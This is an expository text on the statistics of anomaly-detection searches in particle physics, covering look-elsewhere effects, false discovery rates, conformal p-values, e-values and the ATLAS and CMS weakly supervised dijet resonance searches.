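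Training even a single classifier may involve many trials. Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, explain this with a simple search that uses no machine learning. They drew 25,000 background events from a two-dimensional bell curve, divided the plane into 25 squares and picked the square with the largest excess. They then calculated a p-value for that square from the same events, as if they had chosen it beforehand. If the squares were independent, this procedure would produce a p-value of 0.01 or less 22% of the time.

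A neural network does something similar when it learns to tell a data sample from a background sample, as in weak supervision. Each possible setting of its internal weights selects a different region of the data, and training finds a region with an excess. These regions can't be counted because nobody has listed them. Hein and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on the same simulated collisions, which contained no signal, and some of the calculated p-values were exactly zero.

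The simplest fix is to train on half the data and test on the other half. This gave correct p-values, but the classifiers were worse at finding signals because they had fewer events to learn from. Most collider searches of this kind instead use cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until every part has been tested. No classifier scores an event it trained on, but that doesn't guarantee a correct p-value.

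Testing each fifth of the data with a classifier trained on the other four fifths does not fully prevent false discoveries. Suppose a region should contain 1,000 background events and by chance contains 1,100, an excess of about 3.2 sigma. Each fifth of the data then has about 220 events there instead of 200. Any four fifths together have about 880 instead of 800, which is still an excess of 2.8 sigma, so a classifier trained on them is likely to select this region. All five classifiers may do so, and when the physicist adds up the five test samples, the full excess of 100 reappears. The calculated significance is then too high, because it assumes the region was fixed in advance. Small fluctuations cause less trouble, because the five classifiers tend to select different regions.

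Hein and colleagues found that using more parts made the error worse. Stopping the training early removed the error for a neural network on the bell-curve data, but not for boosted decision trees, another common kind of classifier. On simulated collisions, however, the network sometimes began to recognise the signal only after about 40 passes through the data, and by then early stopping had usually restored a version from the first ten.

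Amram and colleagues therefore treat a cross-validated p-value as local. To get a global one, physicists can repeat the entire procedure, including the training and every choice between models, on many simulated data sets that contain only background. The global p-value is the share of these data sets that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. This accounts for any hidden trials in the procedure, because the simulated searches include them too. Grosso and colleagues consider this the best method when the computation is feasible, since it lets physicists use all the data for both training and testing. But at 5 sigma it would take about ten million rounds of training, and the Gross–Vitells shortcut generally does not work for a neural network's output.

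### Why a follow-up needs new data

After finding an excess, physicists want to examine it with a more sensitive search designed for that kind of event. Amram and colleagues warn that this search cannot give a valid p-value if it is run on the same data. Nobody would have designed the search without the excess, and the events that produced the excess are still in the data. In the example with 100 windows, a second look at the window with the excess would find 3 sigma again even if the excess was only noise.

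Simulation does not help here because it leaves out the physicists' decisions. For each artificial data set, one would have to know which excess would have caught their attention and what search they would then have built. A follow-up on the same data can still show whether the excess depends on a faulty part of the detector or a doubtful cut, but Amram and colleagues recommend that physicists not report the follow-up's p-value.

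New data solve the problem, as they did for the 750 GeV excess. If an experiment has finished and no more data will come, Amram and colleagues suggest setting aside 20–50% before the first search and using it only for the follow-up. Significance grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data, which explains the range. With half held back, a follow-up that was merely as sensitive as the first search would match its significance. With 20% held back, the follow-up has a quarter as much data as the first search, and so needs to be twice as sensitive:

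$$2 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.20}{0.80}} = 1.$$

Amram and colleagues think a factor of two is realistic for a search that targets a specific signal. Holding back data weakens the first search, however. An excess that would have reached 5 sigma in the full data would reach about 4.5 with 20% held back and 3.5 with half held back. The smaller reserve seems the better default, because a follow-up can confirm only what the first search has flagged. A reserve of either size works only once, because if physicists look at it, adjust their search and look again, it becomes part of the data they searched.

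The first search can use a lower threshold when new data are available to test what it finds. Grosso and colleagues propose that researchers publish anything above 3 sigma globally in a broad anomaly search as a lead, and claim a discovery only if a targeted search on new data reaches 5 sigma globally.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

A search may produce many leads at once. An astronomer who follows up 50 candidates expects some to be worthless, and mainly wants to know how many. Let $R$ be the number of events someone reports and $V$ the number of those that are really background. The false discovery rate is the average of the false share over many repetitions of the search:

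$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The maximum in the denominator sets the share to zero when there is nothing to report. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes this quantity as roughly the share of investigation effort that is wasted.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to control it in 1995. Given $m$ p-values and a target rate $\alpha$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has four steps:

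1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank $k$ with the limit $\alpha k/m$.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Report that event and every event with a smaller p-value.

Here is an example with ten tests and a target of 10%, so the limit rises by 0.01 at each rank.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
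| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.400 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.10 | no | no |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 5, so the procedure selects the first five events, including the third, even though its p-value is slightly over its limit.

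To see where the limits come from, suppose the astronomer reports every event with a p-value up to 0.041. If all ten events were background, about $10 \times 0.041 = 0.41$ of them would fall below that cut-off by chance. She has five events to report, so the estimated false share is $0.41/5$, or about 8%, which is within the target. Reporting six events would raise it to $0.90/6 = 15\%$, which is above the target. The procedure does not need the base rate because it assumes the worst case, that every event tested is background. If some are real, the true rate of false discoveries is lower than the target.

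The original proof assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli later showed that the procedure also works under a common form of positive dependence, in which a small p-value in one background test tends to accompany small p-values in others. For tests that depend on each other in arbitrary ways, they divided each limit by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. That sum is about 7.5 for 1,000 tests, so the limits become much stricter and real effects are harder to detect.

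The older approach is to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false report. The Bonferroni correction does this by applying the limit $\alpha/m$ to every test. In the table that limit is 0.01, and only two events pass. Grosso and colleagues compared the approaches in 3,000 simulated searches with 50 types of collision, 10 of which contained a signal. They set both error targets to 5%.

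| | Signals found, of 10 | Chance of any false report | Average false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.4 | 4% | under 4% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4.9 | 22% | 4.1% |

Benjamini–Hochberg found over 40% more of the signals, but 22% of searches included a false one. That risk is worth taking for someone choosing which types of collision to study next, but it is far too high for someone about to announce a new particle, for whom the family-wise rate is the right one to control. Geneticists have long been in the first position. They may test millions of genetic variants in a study, expect many real associations, and have the means to check the leads. Particle physicists usually look for at most one new particle at a time, which partly explains why they have seldom used false discovery rates.

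The two rates agree when there is nothing to find. Every report is then false, so the false share is 100% if anything is reported and zero otherwise, and a 10% false discovery rate means a 10% chance of reporting anything at all. Because the false discovery rate is an average, the false share in a particular data set can be far above the rate that the procedure controls, as Song, Jin and Candès (2026) stress in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. They also warn that a researcher who gets too few discoveries at 5% and switches to 10% loses the guarantee, because the data influenced the choice. Their bound on the false share holds at every possible cut-off simultaneously, with a chosen probability such as 90%, so researchers can look at the results before choosing a cut-off.

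### From anomaly scores to p-values

Benjamini–Hochberg requires a p-value for every event, but an autoencoder provides only a score. One way to convert it is to see how the new score ranks among those of events known to be ordinary. Take $n$ such events that played no part in training the detector, and call them the calibration events. The conformal p-value of a new event is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration events that score at least as high}}{n + 1}.$$

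If four of 999 calibration events score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is $5/1000 = 0.005$. This p-value is valid because, if the new event is also ordinary, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being among the top five.

The argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration events and the new event is equally likely. It does not require a good detector, or a bell curve or any other formula for the background. A detector that assigned scores at random would still produce valid p-values, but it would find almost nothing. Switching from speed to energy can reorder the events, but it cannot raise the false positive rate above the chosen level, provided the calibration events go through the same change.

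Exchangeability fails when order or place matters. Hennhöfer and colleagues give the example of data collected over time, since neighbouring readings tend to resemble each other. If a telescope's mirror gathers dust, calibration images from January may be a poor guide to ordinary images in June.

Conformal p-values also have a minimum. With 999 calibration events it is 0.001, however bizarre the new event. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 events and applies Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%. The threshold at rank $k$ is $0.1k/1000 = 0.0001k$, which reaches 0.001 only at rank 10. The procedure therefore selects nothing unless at least 10 events have p-values of 0.001, or at least 20 have p-values of 0.002 or less, or at least 30 have p-values of 0.003 or less, and so on.

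Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, worked out how much this reduces detection with 1,000 calibration events. If a batch of 1,000 contains ten anomalies and the detector scores them all above every ordinary event, the procedure finds all ten. With five equally obvious anomalies, it finds on average 3% of them, and a better detector would not help, because the procedure can find them only when enough ordinary events also get tiny p-values by chance.

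More calibration events would allow smaller p-values. To report a single anomaly among $m$ tests, the smallest p-value has to be at most $\alpha/m$, so $n + 1$ must be at least $m/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 10\%$, 1,000 tests require at least 9,999 calibration events, and the 7 million alerts that the Rubin Observatory could send in one night require about 70 million. Some software fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and reads smaller p-values off its tail, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that this gives up the guarantee. The p-value then depends on the shape of the curve in a region where there are no data to check it.

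Even with enough calibration events, the usual measures of a detector's quality can mislead. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that two detectors equally good overall at ranking anomalies above ordinary events could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they found after this procedure, because only performance at very low false positive rates mattered.

### Evidence as betting gains

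All these methods assume that someone decides in advance when to analyse the data, but people rarely wait until then. If a researcher runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and it keeps growing slowly with more looks. Waiting for a low p-value is like searching many places for an effect, but the search is across time. Grosso and colleagues judge the problem to be modest at 5 sigma, but it matters at the lower thresholds that most other fields use.

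An e-value avoids this problem. It is a measure of evidence $E$ that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if there is only background:

$$E \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[E \mid H_0] \le 1.$$

One can think of it as the winnings of a gambler who stakes 1 dollar against the claim that only background is present. If the claim is true, the gambler should not expect to gain, so the chance of ending up with 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A higher chance would make the average more than 1 dollar. Ending up with 20 dollars is therefore evidence against the claim.

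For example, suppose half of all ordinary events score above a certain mark. A gambler who suspects that something is raising the scores starts with 1 dollar and bets on each new event. The stake grows by 20% if the event scores above the mark and shrinks by 20% if it scores below. If there is only background, the two outcomes are equally likely, so each bet multiplies the stake by $(1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1$ on average. If 60 of the first 100 events score above the mark, the gambler has $1.2^{60} \times 0.8^{40} \approx 7.5$ dollars. If 65 do, the total is about 57 dollars.

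No rule for when to stop playing can make a fair game profitable. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that if there is only background, a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money has at most a probability $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$, however long the game goes on. A researcher can therefore check the total after every event and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. This is useful for monitoring a system continuously, or for auditing an AI model until the evidence is strong enough.

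Searching many places still requires a correction when using e-values. A gambler cannot bet on all 100 windows and keep only the best result, but she can divide the dollar equally between them. Her total is then the average of the 100 e-values, which is itself an e-value even if the windows overlap. For a single window to yield 20 dollars, it has to multiply its one-cent share by 2,000. The correction is about as large as before, but she makes it at the start.

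E-values let a physicist choose when to stop, but a properly calibrated p-value usually detects more when the data set is fixed and analysed once. The gambler must also choose what to bet on before seeing each event, and Grosso and colleagues say it is still unclear how to construct powerful e-values for a search that does not specify its signal.

### When the background is wrong

Every guarantee so far applies when only background is present, and holds only if the description of that background is correct. Suppose a physicist expects 10,000 collisions in each of 100 windows, but the true average is 10,200 because the background estimate is 2% too low. Each count typically varies by about 100 by chance. A count of 10,300 looks like a 3 sigma excess but is only 100 above the true average, so about 16 of the 100 windows will reach it. The earlier calculation still gives a global p-value of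 0.13 for a 3 sigma excess, although at least one window is now almost certain to show one.

More data make this worse. With 100 times as many collisions, the error is still 2%, or 20,000 collisions in each window, but chance moves the counts by only about 1,000, so every window shows an excess of around 20 sigma. No realistic trial factor could explain that as chance. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes a milder case in a scan of five windows. The selection of unusual events had distorted the background into a peak, and correcting for the five windows barely reduced the peak's significance.

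The other methods fail in the same way. If the instrument drifts after collecting the calibration events, ordinary events can get tiny conformal p-values, and Benjamini–Hochberg will report them as discoveries. Drift also makes the gambler's game unfair. If it causes 58% of ordinary events to score above the mark instead of 50%, the dollar will typically grow to more than $100,000 after 1,000 events. Holding back data doesn't help if the same error affects the part held back. Physicists have to test the background to find such an error, for example by running the whole search on data that should contain no signal and checking that it finds none.

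## Searching collider data without a theory of what is there

Most high-energy collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, and simulations of jets are too inaccurate for estimating the background in a search for an excess that may be small. Physicists therefore estimate the background from the same data they are searching. They have developed these methods furthest in searches for a new heavy particle that decays into two jets.

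The search looks for a particle, A, that decays at once into two lighter particles, B and C, each of which decays into a jet. It doesn't depend on any particular theory of A, but it assumes that A has a well-defined mass of a few TeV (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV, or about the mass of 1,000 protons) and that the jets from B and C differ in some way from ordinary QCD jets. Physicists can use the energies and directions of two jets to calculate the mass of whatever produced them. In ordinary collisions, the number of jet pairs falls smoothly as this mass rises. Particle A would add a narrow bump at its own mass.

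Earlier searches would have found a large bump, but anomaly detection might reveal a smaller one by first discarding most of the ordinary jets. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*, and the CMS Collaboration (2024), in *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, both tried this. ATLAS used 139 inverse femtobarns of data and CMS used 138, each equivalent to roughly ten quadrillion proton collisions.

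### One search, step by step

The ATLAS search has six steps:

1. Choose a window of masses 600 GeV wide, such as 2.6 to 3.2 TeV. This is the signal region. The sidebands are the ranges up to 600 GeV below and above it.
2. Use the sidebands to estimate what ordinary jets in the window look like.
3. Train a classifier to tell the real events in the window from this estimated background.
4. Keep the 10% of events with the highest scores, or in a stricter version the 2%.
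5. Fit a smooth curve to the masses of the selected events in the sidebands, extend it across the window, and compare its prediction with the number of selected events there.
6. Move the window up by 300 GeV and start again.

Seven overlapping windows cover masses from 2.6 to 5.0 TeV. The third step uses the weak supervision described earlier, with each window as the sample that may contain more signal.

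The fourth step is where the search gains its power. Suppose a window contains 10,000 ordinary events and 200 from A. Chance moves the count by about 100, so the excess is 2 sigma. If the classifier keeps 1% of the ordinary events and 30% of those from A, then 100 and 60 remain, and the excess is 6 sigma. In general, a selection that keeps a share $\epsilon_s$ of the signal and $\epsilon_b$ of the background multiplies the significance by about

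$$\frac{\epsilon_s}{\sqrt{\epsilon_b}}.$$

A selection that keeps 1% of the background therefore has to keep more than 10% of the signal, or it makes the search worse.

The procedure estimates the background twice: the second step estimates the properties of ordinary jets, and the fifth estimates how many ordinary events should survive the selection. A mistake in the jet properties does not by itself create an excess, because the fifth step makes a new estimate from the selected events. The ATLAS Collaboration expected such mistakes mostly to make the search less sensitive, since the classifier would learn to recognise the mistake instead of the signal.

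If the window contains no signal, the events a classifier selects depend on the random numbers that started its training. ATLAS therefore trained ten classifiers for each window, counted the events that each one selected, and used the median count at each mass. The ten tend to select different kinds of event unless there is a signal, in which case most of them select the same kind.

CMS used twelve overlapping mass windows between about 1.7 and 6.1 TeV. The lowest window contained 4.5 million events and the highest 1,300, so a fixed selection of 1% would have left 13 events in the highest window. For two of its methods, CMS raised the share of events it kept from 1% at low masses to 5% at the highest.

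### Four ways to build the background

The second step is difficult because jets change with the mass of the pair. Suppose ordinary jets have an average mass of 90 GeV just below the window, 100 GeV inside it and 110 GeV just above. The physicist needs a sample with an average of 100 GeV, but cannot copy the events in the window because they may include the signal.

CWoLa Hunting uses the sideband events as they are. In this example, a mixture of events from both sides would have the right average but too few jets near 100 GeV, so the classifier would mistake ordinary jets of 100 GeV for signs of a signal. The method works well only for properties that hardly change with the mass of the pair.

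CATHODE trains a normalising flow on all events outside the window to learn how jet properties depend on mass. The flow then generates artificial events with masses inside the window. As the CMS Collaboration explains in *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025), the flow can produce as many events as needed. CMS generated four times as many as there were real events in the window, to reduce noise in the training.

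CURTAINs adjusts real sideband events. For example, it could move an event from below the window to a mass inside it, and raise a jet mass from 90 GeV to about 100 GeV. The network learns how much to adjust events by training within the sidebands, where real events show what jets look like at each mass.

SALAD starts from simulated events inside the window and corrects the simulation. First, a classifier learns to tell real sideband events from simulated ones. As in CWoLa, its output $A$ for an event gives the ratio of the real density to the simulated one, $A/(1-A)$, and each simulated event is weighted by this ratio. An output of 0.6 gives a weight of 1.5, meaning that real events of this kind are 1.5 times as common as the simulation predicts. Because the classifier also takes the mass of the pair as an input, the physicist can extend the weights into the window.

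| Method | Source of the background sample | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| CWoLa Hunting | Real events from the sidebands | Jet properties hardly depend on the pair's mass |
| CATHODE | Artificial events from a flow | Jet properties change smoothly with mass |
| CURTAINs | Real sideband events, adjusted | Jet properties change smoothly with mass |
| SALAD | Simulated events, reweighted | Errors in the simulation change smoothly with mass |

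Amram and colleagues judge that the methods interpolating into the window perform about equally well. ATLAS ran SALAD and CURTAINs side by side because SALAD starts from simulation and CURTAINs from data, which makes them unlikely to have the same errors. But none of the four methods could correct for an instrument fault that affected only masses inside the window, so the classifier would treat the fault's effects as signal.

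CMS ran three other methods alongside CWoLa Hunting and CATHODE. Tag N' Train assumes that both of A's jets are unusual, so it uses an autoencoder's score for one jet to sort the other. A jet in the window goes into the signal-rich sample if its partner scores in the top 20%, and into the background sample if its partner scores in the bottom 40%. VAE-QR uses a variational autoencoder and doesn't use a mass window in training. QUAK also trains on simulated signals, which roughly represent what a new particle might look like and could help it avoid flagging oddities caused by software bugs. When CMS removed a signal from QUAK's training examples, its sensitivity to that signal fell by about 30%.

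### When the selection creates the bump

A classifier can produce the bump that physicists are looking for even when the data contain only ordinary events. Jets in heavier pairs tend to have more momentum, so a classifier that receives the momentum of each jet can learn to recognise pairs whose mass falls inside the window. It will then select ordinary events inside the window more often than ordinary events outside it.

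Even a slight preference for ordinary events in the window can create a false signal. Suppose the window contains 40,000 ordinary events, and the classifier keeps 1.0% of ordinary events in the sidebands but 1.2% in the window. The curve through the sidebands predicts 400 selected events, but the physicist finds 480, which is a 4 sigma excess with no new particle. Physicists call this background sculpting. Cross-validation does not prevent it, because jet momentum depends on mass in the same way in every part of the data.

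One remedy is to give the classifier only properties that are nearly independent of the pair's mass. In an earlier search, published in 2020, ATLAS used only the masses of the two jets. But this restriction leaves the classifier with little information. When the CMS Collaboration tried a similar version of CWoLa Hunting on two simulated signals, the method did not reach 3 sigma at any signal strength tested.

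In its search, CMS gave CWoLa Hunting seven properties of each jet, including its mass, the number of particles in it and measures of how many cores it has. To hide the mass of the jet pair from the classifier, CMS reweighted the training events so that jets from the window and the sidebands had the same momentum distribution. In tests on simulated background, the mass spectrum of the selected events was badly distorted without this reweighting and fell smoothly with it. CATHODE, SALAD and CURTAINs address the problem through the background sample. If that sample already has the right jet properties for the window, the classifier cannot use the mass to tell it from the data.

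An autoencoder distorts the spectrum for another reason. Very heavy pairs are rare in its training data, so it gives them high scores, and a single threshold would keep too many events at high masses. For VAE-QR, CMS therefore trained a second network to find the score that only 10% of events exceed at each mass. Using that score as the threshold keeps the same share of events at every mass, which preserves the spectrum's shape.

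This correction could also remove a real signal, since a cluster of odd events at one mass would raise the threshold there. CMS reduced this risk by using three quarters of the data to set the threshold for the remaining quarter, and repeating this for each quarter. It then smoothed the threshold with a cubic curve, which changes too gradually to follow a narrow bump.

### The LHC Olympics

Physicists compared many of these methods in a public competition, which the organisers describe in *The LHC Olympics 2020* (2021). Teams received a practice data set and three "black boxes" of simulated collisions whose contents the organisers kept secret. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026) lists what the black boxes contained.

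| Black box | Hidden contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | A heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones and then four quarks, in 834 of a million events |
| 2 | No signal |
| 3 | A particle of 4.2 TeV that decays sometimes into two jets and sometimes into three |

George Stein, Uroš Seljak and Biwei Dai found the particle in the first box by estimating how common each kind of event was at each mass, then looking for kinds that were more common at one mass than at the masses on either side. Counting events could not have revealed it, since a count of a million varies by about 1,000 by chance.

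The second box tested for false alarms. The organisers made it with a different simulation program from the one used for the practice data and changed the settings of the simulated detector, so a method that had only learned to recognise the practice background might have flagged ordinary events as new. The third box tested whether teams had assumed too much about the signal, since a search for pairs of jets could detect only part of it.

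The organisers found it hard to choose signals that were not obvious without the new methods but could still be found with them. They also note that estimating a method's false positive rate is not straightforward. In a competition, the organisers can reveal afterwards that a box contained no signal, but physicists working with real collisions need another way to obtain data without a signal.

### How ATLAS found a bias

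One source of such data is a control region, which contains real collisions that should include almost no signal. A heavy particle tends to send its two jets out at similar angles to the beam, while ordinary collisions often produce jets at very different angles. ATLAS and CMS searched jet pairs with similar angles and used pairs with very different angles as a control region. CMS found no significant excess in its control region with any method.

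The choice of control region depends on an assumption about the signal. Amram and colleagues point out that a new particle decaying into three or more jets could put unusual events in the control region. The jets there also differ somewhat from those in the search, so a method could pass the test and still fail in the search itself.

Simulation lets physicists apply exactly the same selection as in the search, but it has other weaknesses. CMS had only enough simulated background to match about a fifth of its real data, and a small sample may not reveal a small bias. Giving each simulated event a larger weight does not help, because a hundred events that each count once contain more noise than 10,000 that each count as a hundredth, and a classifier can learn different things from them. Simulation is an especially poor test of SALAD, which has no errors to correct if the same simulation supplies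 both the background sample and the test data.

ATLAS added a third check, called Down-Up-Sampling. The physicists trained a generative model on a small random fraction of the events they planned to search, then used it to produce artificial data sets of the full size. Random selection does not change the share of signal events, but it makes a small signal hard to learn. A 3 sigma signal in the full data would fall below 1 sigma in a tenth of it, and a smooth model would probably miss it. The model can still learn how the properties of ordinary jets depend on one another.

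To test this, the physicists added an artificial signal to the control region, strong enough to produce a 3 sigma excess in the search. After they thinned the data and generated a full-size set, the search found no excess.

They then ran the whole search on ten artificial data sets. A mass window passed if the median significance was below 1 sigma and the results varied by less than 1 sigma. Seven of the eight planned windows passed, and ATLAS dropped the lowest one, which failed. In that region, jet masses depend on the mass of the pair differently than at higher masses, which made the background harder to estimate. Amram and colleagues note that the control region and the simulation had not fully revealed this bias.

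For the other seven windows, ATLAS used the artificial data to measure any remaining bias and subtracted it from the final significance. The largest correction was 0.5 sigma. ATLAS let the correction reduce an excess but never increase one.

The check may be too easy to pass, because generative models tend to produce smoother data than nature does, and another generative model may imitate such data more easily than real data. CURTAINs and CATHODE both contain generative models, so they could do better on artificial data than on real collisions. ATLAS generated its test data with a different type of network, which should reduce the problem. The artificial data were, if anything, too easy, so the failure in the lowest window is more informative than the success in the others.

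### Hidden signals

A search that raises no false alarms may still miss real signals, so physicists measure its power to detect them with injection tests, in which they add simulated signals to the data and rerun the whole search. With weak supervision, they also have to retrain every classifier, because the classifier improves as the signal grows and physicists can learn little about a weak signal from a test with a strong one. CMS trained its classifiers five times for each signal size, with a different random set of signal events each time.

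The most important comparison is with an inclusive search, which looks for a bump among all pairs of jets without selecting unusual ones. The table compares the CMS Collaboration's best method with that search for several signals with a mass of 3 TeV. A gain of 2 means the method could rule out a signal half as large as the inclusive search could.

| Cores in the two jets | Masses of B and C | Best method | Gain over the inclusive search |
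|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 400 GeV each | VAE-QR | 7.1 |
| 5 and 5 | 400 GeV each | Tag N' Train | 3.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 170 GeV each | QUAK | 2.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 GeV each | CATHODE | 0.9 |
| 1 and 2 | ordinary quark and 80 GeV | CATHODE | 0.4 |

The methods worked best when both jets were complicated. If one jet came from an ordinary quark, the selection removed so much signal that even the best method did worse than no selection. A very light B or C causes a similar problem, because it moves so fast that its two quarks travel almost together and the jet seems to have one core.

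The table somewhat overstates how well the methods would perform, because it picks the best one for each signal after the results are known. In a real search, nobody knows which method to trust.

Dedicated searches remain more sensitive to the signals they target. For one of the test signals, a particle that decays into three W bosons, an earlier CMS search had set much stricter limits than any of the anomaly detectors could. But a selection designed for one signal can make a search for another less sensitive than the inclusive search. This happened when a standard selection for jets with two cores was applied to jets with three, while every anomaly detector improved on the inclusive search for both kinds of jet. For most of the signals that CMS tested, nobody had run a dedicated search in this mass range.

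ATLAS injected about 20 kinds of signal, each large enough to produce a 3 sigma excess in the number of events. For most of them, the classifier raised the significance above 3 sigma. ATLAS also compared three sets of jet properties. The set that worked for the broadest range of signals combined the jet masses with a measure of whether each jet has two cores. An extra property gives the classifier more to learn from but also more noise to fit, and adding a measure for three cores brought no clear improvement, even for jets that had three.

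### What the two searches found

Neither experiment found a new particle. These were the largest local excesses in CMS:

| Method | Largest excess | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| CATHODE-b | 2.9 sigma | 2.3 TeV |
| QUAK | 2.6 sigma | 4.7 TeV |
| VAE-QR | 2.3 sigma | 4.9 TeV |
| CATHODE | 2.2 sigma | 2.3 TeV |
| Tag N' Train and CWoLa Hunting | below 1.5 sigma | |

CATHODE-b is a version of CATHODE that also uses information on whether a jet seems to contain a bottom quark. The methods used the same collisions and almost the same jet properties, so the two excesses at 2.3 TeV are not independent evidence.

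CMS tested masses from 1.8 to 6 TeV in steps of 100 GeV, using six methods if CATHODE-b counts separately. That makes up to 258 tests, many of which overlap. If they were equivalent to 100 independent tests, chance would produce an excess of at least 2.9 sigma in about one search in six.

The largest excess in ATLAS was 1.24 sigma with SALAD and 1.26 with CURTAINs. The ATLAS windows cover 4.7 and 4.9 TeV, so the lack of a larger excess there makes the CMS results at those masses look more like chance. But ATLAS did not check the largest CMS excess, at 2.3 TeV. Its lowest remaining window started at 2.6 TeV, because the one below had been dropped after failing the test with artificial data.

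ATLAS also found fewer events than expected in its lowest remaining window. When the classifiers used only jet masses and kept 10% of events, the deficit was 2.98 sigma with SALAD and 2.54 sigma with CURTAINs. The particles ATLAS was looking for would add events, so a deficit cannot be evidence for one. It could come from chance or from a background estimate that was slightly too high. The deficit also made the limits on new particles in that window look stricter, because seeing fewer events than expected lets physicists rule out smaller signals.

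### Finding the top quark without labels

Injected signals are simulated. For a test with real particles, CMS needed something physicists already knew was in the data. No known heavy particle decays into two unusual jets in the way the search assumes, so the physicists used pairs of top quarks. Top-quark jets have three cores, but the pairs have no single mass, so they form no bump.

CMS therefore adapted the method by training classifiers without labels on real jets at lower masses and looking for a peak in the mass of a single jet. According to Amram and colleagues, top quarks made up less than 1% of the sample before the selection and most of it afterwards. Vami reports a peak near 175 GeV from complete top quarks and another near 80 GeV from jets that contained only the W boson from the decay. A simple estimate of the significance exceeded 10 sigma.

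The physicists then tried to identify what they had found as if they did not already know. They scrambled one jet property at a time and measured how much the anomaly scores changed. The scores depended most on the jet's mass, signs of a bottom quark and a measure of whether the jet had three cores. The most anomalous jets had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and had three cores, which fits a top quark.

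This is the best evidence so far that weak supervision can pick out a rare particle in real collider data and help physicists identify it. It is weaker evidence that the full search works. CMS had to change both the training and the final analysis, so the test did not check the fit to the mass spectrum of jet pairs, which is the step that sculpting would undermine. The physicists also knew that the data contained top quarks and roughly what mass to expect.

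### Choosing unusual events in real time

A search can examine only the collisions that the Level-1 trigger has passed on. Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* that the rules physicists write for such triggers favour simple events. ATLAS and CMS have triggers for one or two electrons, for example, but none designed for four electrons or for two electrons with two muons (heavier relatives of the electron). The trigger could therefore discard the collisions that produced a new particle if it decayed in an unusual way.

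AXOL1TL and CICADA, the two CMS algorithms introduced earlier, are meant to reduce this risk. They run on programmable chips with little room for a large neural network. To save space, AXOL1TL runs only the first half of a variational autoencoder and calculates its score from the compressed numbers, without rebuilding the event. CICADA uses a small network trained to predict the score that a much larger autoencoder would give.

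The algorithms also take different inputs. AXOL1TL uses particles and jets that the trigger has already identified, while CICADA uses the pattern of energy measured by the detector's calorimeters before the trigger identifies anything. CICADA could therefore detect a pattern that the trigger would not identify as a particle.

The anomaly-detection triggers selected four billion events in 2024, which shows that anomaly detection can run throughout a year of data-taking while adding little to the Level-1 output. Vami reports that events no other trigger would have kept made up less than 1% of that output. Among AXOL1TL's events with two muons, the Z boson and a lighter particle, the J/psi, both stand out. AXOL1TL increased the share of Z bosons, which are rarer and more energetic, more than the share of J/psi particles.

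This evidence supports the claim that AXOL1TL favours energetic events that are rare in a random sample. Vami draws a broader conclusion, that an algorithm with no model of new physics selects exactly the events that physicists would find interesting. A new particle might produce rare, energetic events, but it might also leave faint or simple traces that score low. Recording more Z bosons would not show how often the triggers would miss such traces.

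The four billion events so far provide no evidence for or against a new particle, because selecting them was not a search. To use them in a search, physicists need to know how many ordinary events of each kind should pass the trigger. The trigger's score may depend on mass or energy, so the selection could distort the shape of the background distribution before the analysis begins. A control sample chosen without the anomaly trigger would help measure this effect.

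### Can an unexplained excess be a discovery?

In *Searching high and low*, the philosopher Koberinski asks what else physicists would need to claim a discovery if one of these searches found a convincing excess. A direct detection lets them infer the cause from the result with little further theory. The standard example is a bump in a mass spectrum, from which they can infer a particle and its mass. An indirect detection shows only that the established theory fails somewhere.

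Koberinski divides the path from an indirect detection to a discovery into three stages. The first is a discrepancy between theory and measurement. If the discrepancy persists despite better measurements and calculations, it becomes an anomaly (a stricter use of the word than elsewhere in this subject). A discovery also requires evidence of what causes the anomaly. Mercury's orbit was an anomaly for Newton's theory of gravity long before general relativity explained it by the curvature of spacetime.

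Many discrepancies do not get past the first stage. In 2021, measurements of the muon's magnetism differed from the theoretical prediction by 4.2 sigma. Physicists then improved a difficult part of the calculation, which moved the prediction towards the measurement. In the final comparison, the difference was smaller than its uncertainty. The error had been in the expected value, which plays the same role as the background in a collider search.

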